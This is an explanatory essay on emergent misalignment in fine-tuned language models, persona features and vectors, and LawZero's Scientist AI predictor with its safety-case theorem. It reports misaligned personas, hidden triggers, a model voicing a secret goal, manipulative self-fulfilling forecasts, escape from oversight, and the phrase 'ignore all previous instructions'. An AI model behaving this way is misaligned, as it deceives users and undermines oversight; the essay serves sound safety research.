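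However, the misalignment may persist under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in this way gave misaligned answers after innocuous instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The educational control also caused more misalignment than it had seemed to. GPT-4.1 models trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers wrapped ordinary questions in wording about preparing a class. GPT-4o models hardly ever did.

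Diluting the bad examples has a similar result. When GPT-4o was trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, so a developer who had run only the standard test would have wrongly thought the model safe.

These models seem to have learned something closer to the narrow character, one that behaves badly only in contexts resembling the bad examples. Predicting a mixed dataset accurately requires this, since the format of a request does indicate which kind of reply will follow. Some triggers are harder to defend as inferences. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers matching Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When later questions used the format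 from those examples, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led many of the models to say they were Hitler. The opposite instruction should have made this less likely, so the models were apparently responding to the words the two instructions share.

### Finding personas inside the network

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents these activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set of features, many of which people can interpret. Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction from the activations while the model generates text, to see how the output changes.

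Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in pretraining documents on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced their misalignment. The change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

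Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the network many personas, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious persona is an easy way to lower the loss because it raises the probability of every bad answer in the fine-tuning data at once, but it also brings out the persona's other behavior. Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona, which supports this idea.

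A single evil character doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour, though. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any one feature.

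Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice, these models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B with one feature, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%. As a check, the researchers steered three of the models with randomly chosen features whose activity had also shifted. The random features produced coherent misaligned answers at average rates of at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen by their meaning.

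Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona account could explain this difference, because the answers come from the assistant and so are evidence about its character, whereas a villain's speech in a story is evidence about the villain. The machine-written phrasing could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

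### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Researchers can also look for a trait without a sparse autoencoder, using the persona vectors that Chen and others introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language and takes the difference between the average activations from two groups of responses. Chen and others found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors were involved whether a prompt or fine-tuning had brought out the trait, which suggests that both act on some of the same mechanisms.

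A vector can affect behavior other than the trait it is named for. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on made-up answers while adding the hallucination vector, to reduce how much training built the trait into the weights. At the strongest setting, all three models still expressed the trait at a level of 70% or more. Yet the success rate of one set of harmful requests fell from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and by at least 39 percentage points in the other two models. The vector had affected refusals far more than hallucination. Each result comes from a single run, but such side effects make it risky to treat a direction as the location of one trait.

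*The Assistant Axis* concerns the whole character instead of one trait. Researchers had three post-trained models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, with five instructions per role. They averaged each model's activations for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's default assistant. The resulting direction nearly matched the one along which the roles varied most, with analysts and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

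A model's position on this axis changes during a conversation. Coding and editing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about the model's own nature moved them away. Movement away from that end correlated moderately with harmful replies to a later request (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant but the demon was more harmful. Preventing the activations from moving too far from the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that impose a persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

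### What the studies establish about base models

Most of this work used post-trained models, including the main experiments on inoculation prompting, persona vectors, and steering with the toxic persona feature. The version of GPT-4o without safety training counts as post-trained too, because developers had still trained it to answer users.

There is less evidence on emergent misalignment in base models. Schreiber and Goldstein used sentence completions, which a base model can handle without learning a chat format. The base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-30B each became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in one of two training runs. The post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in both runs, by about twice as much. The effect apparently does not require a finished assistant, but a well-defined one may make it stronger or more consistent.

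The features that Wang and colleagues found respond to pretraining text, so they probably originated in pretraining. The Assistant Axis provides more direct evidence. When the researchers gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B role-playing answers written by the post-trained version, the main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. The axis therefore seems to exist before post-training. At that stage it probably distinguishes kinds of people, since steering base models along it made them describe themselves as helpful people. It probably becomes associated with being an AI later.

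### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues bring these findings together in the persona selection model, which extends the idea in *Simulators* to finished assistants. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of the base model's many personas, the Assistant. If they are right, the Assistant's traits explain most of what an AI assistant does.

Besides emergent misalignment, there are cases where a model learned about the Assistant from plain statements. Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so, but it wrote in German when told to answer as Pangolin. In another study, a model trained to use archaic bird names also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have.

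Finished assistants also show traces of characters in the training text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. This goal is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded it.

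Some behaviour fits the account less well. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Strings of apparent gibberish can make a model comply with harmful requests, although no plausible character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, just as a character in a story may state a falsehood because the author doesn't know better.

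That explanation is reasonable for each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and any other behaviour can be called a failed portrayal. The theory is most useful where it predicts how an example will generalise, as it does for the effect of asking for insecure code.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned in post-training, in which case interpretability research would overestimate the evidence for their view. Post-trained models do have some new features, such as ones related to refusal, though these made up less than 1% of the features in one study.

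### Whether anything behind the characters has aims

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that produces it might have goals too. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this question. The "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at one extreme. It holds that the network is an agent with alien goals, which plays the Assistant only because this serves those goals and could stop doing so. At the other extreme, the network resembles an operating system or a simulation engine and has no goals of its own, though the Assistant may pursue some.

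The first argument for the engine is that post-training may need to add little. A pretrained network can already represent agents with many different goals, so adapting one is a simple way to fit examples of a helpful assistant. Building a new agent from nothing would be harder, and training tends to reuse what is there. Finished assistants also mostly write like base models outside the chat format. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a code file. We might expect an agent with settled aims to show them there. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also locates agency in the characters, and argues that personas as stable as the assistant and the "evil" one can help distinguish individual minds.

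Reinforcement learning is one reason to think the network itself can have agency, apart from any character it plays. Networks that started with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. Their goal-directed play can't have come from a persona, so training by reward can create agency without one. As developers spend more on such training, a finished model may depend less on the characters it learned in pretraining. This is no reason to expect aims in a base model, which has had no reward training.

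An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write as a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies. An investigator who studied only the characters' honesty would miss the deception.

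Marks and colleagues report one experiment that directly compares a base model with its finished version. A user's message offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. The model then continues the user's message with the result. In one example, where heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the finished model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the finished model favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

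For a fair coin, the base model's answer is the right prediction, with an expected log-loss of about 0.7 nats, compared with 2.4 for the finished model in the example. Post-training has moved the model away from accurate prediction in a direction that suits the Assistant, even when the Assistant is not speaking. This rules out the view that a finished assistant is still purely a predictor of text, but leaves open whose preference it is. The network might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits might carry over into everything the network writes, or the network might have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way.

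### Characters more capable than any in the text

Some critics accept the persona account for current assistants but doubt it will last. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that the pretraining text contains no real examples of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If reward training made the Assistant superintelligent, the network would have to extrapolate how such a character thinks and what it values. People develop their values through a different process, so the essay predicts that the character's values would diverge from what people would endorse after growing wiser.

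The argument's point about missing examples is strong, because this is another context outside the support. The conclusion that the extrapolation will go badly needs further argument. One commenter replied that people who greatly enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example to follow. Another expected motives to persist as ability grew, since the model would never have to guess afresh how a superintelligence behaves. This commenter saw the danger in an Assistant that was only pretending to be good and would stop pretending once it had enough power. A third suggested aiming for trustworthy, human-level AI safety researchers, of whom the training text does contain examples.

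Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they call this an intuitive impression. They expect the account to be most at risk where developers train models on work that no human-like character does, such as operating hundreds of factories directly.

### Observations that could separate the views

If a network has an aim of its own, that aim should affect the text whichever character is speaking, even one who would oppose the aim. If the network is only an engine, its departures from accurate prediction should look like ordinary mistakes or some character's traits. Researchers could therefore repeat the coin experiment in stories with no assistant, or with a narrator who likes what the Assistant dislikes. They could also suppress the internal directions associated with the Assistant. Leakage from the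 character would be the better explanation if the preference disappeared, but the case for an aim in the network would be much stronger if the same preference survived in every setting.

We would expect the base model's even odds from a predictor without aims, but they are weak evidence against hidden aims. The experiment tested for the finished Assistant's preferences, so a base model with an unrelated goal would also have given 50%, and a capable network hiding a goal could have done so too. To detect such a goal, researchers would need internal evidence, such as a representation of one goal that stays active across unrelated characters and whose removal changes how all of them behave.

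## Arguments from base models to other predictors

Nobody has yet trained a predictor of what is true at the scale of a base model, so any argument about how such a predictor would behave has to start from what base models do. The same facts about base models can support quite different conclusions, depending on the argument's other premises.

### Three readings of the evidence

One argument is that base models refute the precise-target claim. It has three premises, which would together make the claim false: the claim implies that any system close to the single optimum of its objective will behave safely, base models are fairly close to such an optimum, and base models write as swindlers and hostile machines when a prompt calls for it.

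This argument is valid, but it barely depends on base models. The example of the deceivers shows by arithmetic alone that a precise predictive target can require bad conduct, because a perfect predictor writes falsehoods 44% of the time after the boast about gullible customers. Base models show that this also happens in practice. However, the 2025 argument for Scientist AI concerned one target, the probability that a statement is true, so a counterexample with a different target does not refute it.

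A defender can cite the same behaviour as confirmation. Developers trained base models to match the conditional probabilities of a body of text, and the models came fairly close on many of the available tests. The text includes the words of liars, so a model that writes as a liar is doing what its training target requires. The defender can then argue that training a model on a better target should improve its conduct.

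The premise that bad outputs come from the training text is most convincing for popular myths, where researchers predicted the direction of the effect in advance. It is weaker for strange prompts, because nobody knows the right probabilities there. Attributing every bad output to the training text also makes the premise impossible to test. The last step of the argument assumes that a network can learn the better target as easily as the old one, but pretraining text supplies the next token after every prediction, while no dataset supplies the truth of most contested claims.

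On a more cautious reading, base models are only a partial test of the claim, because a low average loss can hide rare errors, safety depends largely on rare and unfamiliar cases, and most measurements used ordinary text or quiz questions. These points are hard to dispute, but some experiments did involve unfamiliar cases. Tice and colleagues, for instance, sharply reduced a base model's misaligned choices by changing about 1% of its training text. So where the training text gives little guidance, a model's behavior can vary a great deal without any change in the loss function.

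The three readings are compatible if the claim is split in two. Evidence from base models can refute the claim that any precise predictive target is safe and still support the claim that training moves a network towards its target on familiar text. How much of this applies to another predictor depends on how similar it is to base models.

### Recording claims instead of repeating them

Scientist AI is the best-developed case for comparison. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is working on it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that making a system honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

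The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A base model can also give this sentence a probability, but that number measures how likely someone is to write it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a change to the training data in which software would sort every record into one of two kinds. Measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements would count as facts. Everything else would become a report that a particular source said something, with the venue and date. For instance, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would appear only as something the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said in 2025.

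The truth of a claim is then a hidden variable. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden variables that might account for a record. Whenever a source asserts X, one of these must be "X is true". The Predictor assigns probabilities to the variables, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the variables help explain the data.

If writers repeat a myth 70% of the time, a base model is correct to predict the myth with 70% probability. The Predictor should also give 70% to the statement that the next writer will repeat the myth, but it should give a separate probability to the myth being true. If that probability starts at 50%, and a measurement then comes in that is 20 times more likely if the myth is false, the probability falls to 1/21, or about 5%.

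This calculation assumes that writers would repeat the claim equally often whether or not it was true. If true claims were repeated more often than false ones, the assertions would count as evidence too, but the data don't directly show how reliable the writers are. "The claim is true and 70% of writers believe it" gives any collection of assertions exactly the same probability as "the claim is false and 70% of writers believe it". Only other evidence and the prior can separate these explanations. With prior odds of four to one in favour of the claim, the same measurement would leave its probability at 17%. The target is unique for a given prior, but it depends on which prior is chosen.

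The LawZero team expects factual explanations to do better than explanations based only on people's habits of speech, because one fact can account for many records. For example, if a chemical compound has a certain property, this explains what many people say about it in different contexts. An explanation based only on habits of speech has to treat each context separately. The team presents this as an assumption that needs testing.

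In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on contradictory data and found that their preference for correct answers depended on how compressible the errors were, rather than on truth as such. A false system of beliefs with simple, consistent rules might therefore be hard to reject, particularly on subjects with few measurements.

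There seems to be no public report of a trained Scientist AI yet. The safety case sets requirements for the relabelling but does not provide a finished algorithm. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed conceptual papers and a study of existing language models, but no results from a trained Predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) says LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models.

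### Which failures would carry over

The table compares a base model with the Predictor as LawZero describes it.

| Feature | Base model | Scientist AI's Predictor | What base models suggest about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Log-loss on the next token | An objective that only the correct probabilities minimise | A low average can hide rare errors |
| Data | Text as people and machines wrote it | Similar text with sources attached, plus measurements and proofs | Results depend on which records developers choose |
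| Target | What the text source would write next | Whether a statement is true, given the data and a prior | Little, because the truth often never appears in the data |
| Queries | Any string | Statements, including ones about the effects of actions | Answers to unfamiliar queries depend on generalisation |
| Sampling | Software draws one token and continues from it | The system answers directly or averages over sampled explanations | Less, because one random draw need not decide the answer |
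| Use | Chatbots and agents | Forecasts, guardrails and parts of agents | Harm depends on what people connect to the output |

If the relabelling worked, it would remove several failures of base models. The Predictor would not have to endorse a myth just because many people repeat it. A user would gain little by typing "I am an honest person", since this would only give the Predictor evidence that someone had typed it. LawZero expects the same of "ignore all previous instructions", a common trick for getting round a chatbot's rules.

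Invented facts would also be less of a problem. A base model has to guess an obscure person's birthday, whereas the Predictor could give each day of the year a probability of about 1 in 365, so the user would see the uncertainty.

Averaging would help where a base model treats its own random choice as evidence, as in the biopsy example. The Predictor could sample many explanations, some with cancer and some without, and average its answer over them. The design also treats released predictions as interventions rather than as evidence, a distinction Ortega and colleagues used to explain self-delusion.

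Another part of LawZero's plan is to train the Predictor without regard to the consequences of its deployed answers. This alone would not remove the hostile characters, because ordinary pretraining on a fixed corpus already comes close to meeting that condition. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that sampling from a language model often produces agentic behaviour anyway, because the people it imitates are agents. Any improvement in this respect would have to come from the relabelling and the questions people ask.

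The network would still contain the knowledge needed to write those characters. The LawZero team argues that a good Predictor would keep all of a language model's ability to predict text. For any opening passage, someone could ask for the probability that the next token is "the", then ask the same about every other token. Together, the answers would reproduce a base model's next-token probabilities, and software could sample from them to write lies for a swindler character.

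Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict public queries to a factual mode and bar questions about what agents would do. Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. This protection comes from software around the Predictor rather than from its training objective.

Errors on rare queries would also remain, but LawZero, unlike developers of base models, can choose which queries to train on, and the safety case requires a minimum share for questions about harm. If that share were 1% and the average excess loss were 0.001 nats, the average excess loss on those questions could be at most 0.1 nats, compared with the limit of 1,000 nats for a one-in-a-million context in ordinary text. However, a particular question about harm could still be very rare within that 1%.

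Training on a question also does not supply the answer. Nobody observes whether an imaginary attack would have succeeded, so the Predictor has to base its answer on consistency with the rest of the data. This differs greatly from log-loss on text, where every forecast is scored against an actual outcome.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

When people act on a forecast, they can change the true probabilities, as with forecasts of inflation or crime. In the share-price example, this meant that one correct forecast had a lower loss than another. In other cases, the forecast with the lowest loss is incorrect.

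Suppose that fans hurry to buy concert tickets when they hear that the concert may sell out. If the published forecast is p, the true probability of a sell-out is

q(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Suppose a forecast of p makes the true probability of an event 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is then 60%, because it makes the true probability 60%. Its expected log-loss is 0.673 nats. A forecast of 82% makes the true probability 71%, so it is wrong by 11 points. Its expected log-loss is 0.638 nats, so the dishonest forecast scores better even though log-loss is strictly proper.

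To see why, write the expected loss as

L(p) = −q(p) ln p − [1 − q(p)] ln(1 − p)

Changing p has two effects on this quantity. It changes the score for each outcome, and it changes how often each outcome occurs. At the honest forecast, the first effect has a slope of zero because log-loss is strictly proper. The slope that remains is

L′(p) = −q′(p) ln[p / (1 − p)]

This is zero only if the forecast has no influence or the honest forecast happens to be 50%. In the example, it is −0.5 × ln 1.5, or about −0.20, so raising the forecast above 60% lowers the loss. The problem also extends beyond log-loss. For any smooth strictly proper rule on yes-or-no events, there is at most one probability at which an influential forecaster has no incentive to move the forecast up or down from the honest one.

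Training on a fixed corpus removes the incentive to influence outcomes through forecasts. No forecast can alter existing text, so the outcome probability q does not depend on the forecast p (q′(p) = 0), and the honest forecast again has the lowest loss. But the network's behaviour on old text does not determine what it will do once people act on its forecasts.

The Scientist AI design addresses this by having the network estimate the probability of a sell-out separately for each possible published forecast. In the example, the correct estimates are 55% if the published forecast is 50%, 60% if it is 60%, and 65% if it is 70%. Code outside the network then searches for a forecast that equals the probability it would bring about, which here is 60%.

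Sometimes several forecasts will pass this test. The safety case would allow the code to select the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm, as long as people can audit the selection rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits to the least about the future. They describe getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions as an open problem.

### How retraining could bring the incentive back

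LawZero calls its broader requirement consequence-invariance. Informally, the loss, the training updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can still learn to predict those consequences.

The formal definition involves swapping futures that are equally probable beforehand. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence its direction. If we swap left and right everywhere, training must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. It therefore does not favor a predictor that steers the marker to a point on the right over one that steers it to the matching point on the left.

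The LawZero team notes that the symmetry does not rule out a predictor that always steers the marker back to the centre, because such a predictor would be its own mirror image. The team also says the requirement is strong and would be difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

Consequence-invariance applies to a single training run on a fixed dataset. Developers may record the effects of deployed answers and include them in the data for a later run, but this need not reward manipulation. For example, suppose the concert forecaster starts at 30%, and each new version predicts the sell-out rate that the previous version caused. The forecasts rise to 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%, and approach the honest figure of 60%.

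The incentive returns if forecasters are selected for their success in the world. A developer might run several versions at once and keep the one with the lowest log-loss on real concerts. The version that predicts 82% would beat the version that predicts 60%, even if the developer had trained both only on old records. The safety case forbids choosing versions this way within a run. But companies also decide which designs to fund or copy based on how earlier products performed, and a rule about a single run does not cover those decisions.

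Continual training, where one network keeps learning from the results of its own forecasts, could create a tighter feedback loop between forecasts and training data. If a habit makes later data easier to predict, it produces little loss, so training does little to correct it. A weak version of this loop may already exist for base models, since developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens that earlier models generated. If developers select that text by how well the resulting models perform in use, the consequences of using those models influence training, even though the loss is still ordinary log-loss.

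### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with a sound target and no reward for manipulation, training might produce an imperfect network that is dangerous by accident. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability of this:

ν(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here ν is the distribution of predictors that training might produce by a given step, allowing for random starting points and other chance events. The left side is therefore the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by that step.

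The definition of "dangerous" starts with a harmful event that the designers specify, such as an escape from human oversight. It also assumes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system declines to answer.

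The theorem classifies a predictor by how much higher the log-odds of the harmful event are when the guarded system answers questions than when it never answers any. A predictor is dangerous if this increase exceeds a threshold that the designers choose. An increase of 0.69, for instance, means that the odds have doubled.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when randomly initialised predictors are grouped into narrow bands by their loss. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. The probability of a dangerous predictor after training is at most R_shell times C_bad, because this limit holds within every band and therefore for any mixture of bands. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million.

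The theorem requires that some finite C_bad exists and that training cannot reach predictors that were impossible at the start. These conditions are fairly mild, but they do not ensure that the bound is useful. If C_bad were a billion in the example, the bound would be 100% and rule out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on less formal arguments that both quantities are small.

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The LawZero team imagines the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where it would have to approve 100 harmful turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The argument about C_bad is that no training signal rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only through accidental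 correlations.

Studies of language models suggest that it is unrealistic to treat a network's answers as independent, because one change inside the network can alter a very large number of them in a coordinated way. Strengthening a single internal feature was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and so was fine-tuning it on insecure code.

The LawZero team says that the theorem does not assume independence and that the numbers are only illustrative. In an appendix, the team also accepts that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. The team could reply that the insecure-code data gave the network bad replies to reproduce, which relabelling is supposed to prevent. That would answer this example, but networks trained on relabelled data could still make errors with a common cause.

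Low-loss bands pose another difficulty. It would be surprising if a typical random network could carry out a complex harmful plan, but a random network that happened to have very low loss would be an excellent model of the world, including people who plan and deceive. Intuitions about typical random networks are therefore little help in estimating what fraction of low-loss networks would be dangerous. The team suggests searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors, and notes that finding many would refute a small R_shell, while finding none would not prove that R_shell is small.

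The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It measures harm using the ideal probabilities given the data, so it can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The team has to assume separately that a guarded system with those ideal probabilities would be safe over a whole deployment, because many small, acceptable risks could add up to an unacceptable one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

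### Critics and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that training on human data would bring back a model that can play malicious characters. The LawZero team's own argument about next-token prediction partly supports this, since the Predictor would have to know what such characters would write. But relabelling changes how the model answers an ordinary question. A base model may answer as a conspiracy theorist would, while the Predictor should do so only if asked what a conspiracy theorist would say.

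The essay also warns that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to work on the problem. The Predictor returns only probabilities, but developers could connect it to software that proposes thousands of plans and keeps the one most likely to succeed. Similarly, a program that only rates chess moves can play chess if someone always makes its top-rated move.

LawZero would put such choices in code that people can inspect, and the guardrail would check each action. That code is easier to audit than an aim hidden in a network's weights. But a powerful search would tend to find unusual plans, for which the guardrail's estimates are hardest to check.

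Another objection in the essay is that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting, because the same correlations can fit several causal explanations. One commenter replied that causes generally precede their effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The author responded that a system relying on this would index human knowledge rather than do science.

The objection is too strong, because the training data can include experiments that people have already done. If doctors assigned a drug at random and more of the treated patients recovered, a system that only reads the results can still learn about the drug's effect. But new questions may need new experiments, which Scientist AI would not seek out. Fornasiere and colleagues say that it would average over two equally supported theories without trying to discover which was right.

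*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* suggests that a predictor might choose its outputs for their effects. A commenter objected that its examples assume an advanced agent locked in a box, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. The reply was that the model that best fits the observations may itself be such an agent, because agents are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Evidence from base models does not settle this, since researchers still disagree about whether anything behind the characters these models produce has aims. The LawZero team intends its bound to cover a hidden agent as well as ordinary errors, so its response is only as strong as the case that C_bad and R_shell are small.

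A network might also have knowledge that it never expresses. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that we can trust the system when it expresses high confidence, though it may withhold what it knows. According to the safety case, the Explainer would help by putting the Predictor's reasoning into words, though some internal knowledge may not be expressible this way.

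Researchers could test part of the proposal on an existing language model. The safety case rules out starting from such a model for the real Predictor, but says that fine-tuning one on relabelled data could provide evidence about the approach. The result might also matter commercially, because Patriquin reports that LawZero hopes to integrate its methods into what companies such as Cohere have already built.

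A useful test would add many records of people repeating a claim they had all copied from one source. The model should then assign a higher probability to another person repeating the claim, while the probability it assigns to the claim being true should hardly change. If both rose together, the model would still be treating popularity as evidence of truth, despite the new labels.
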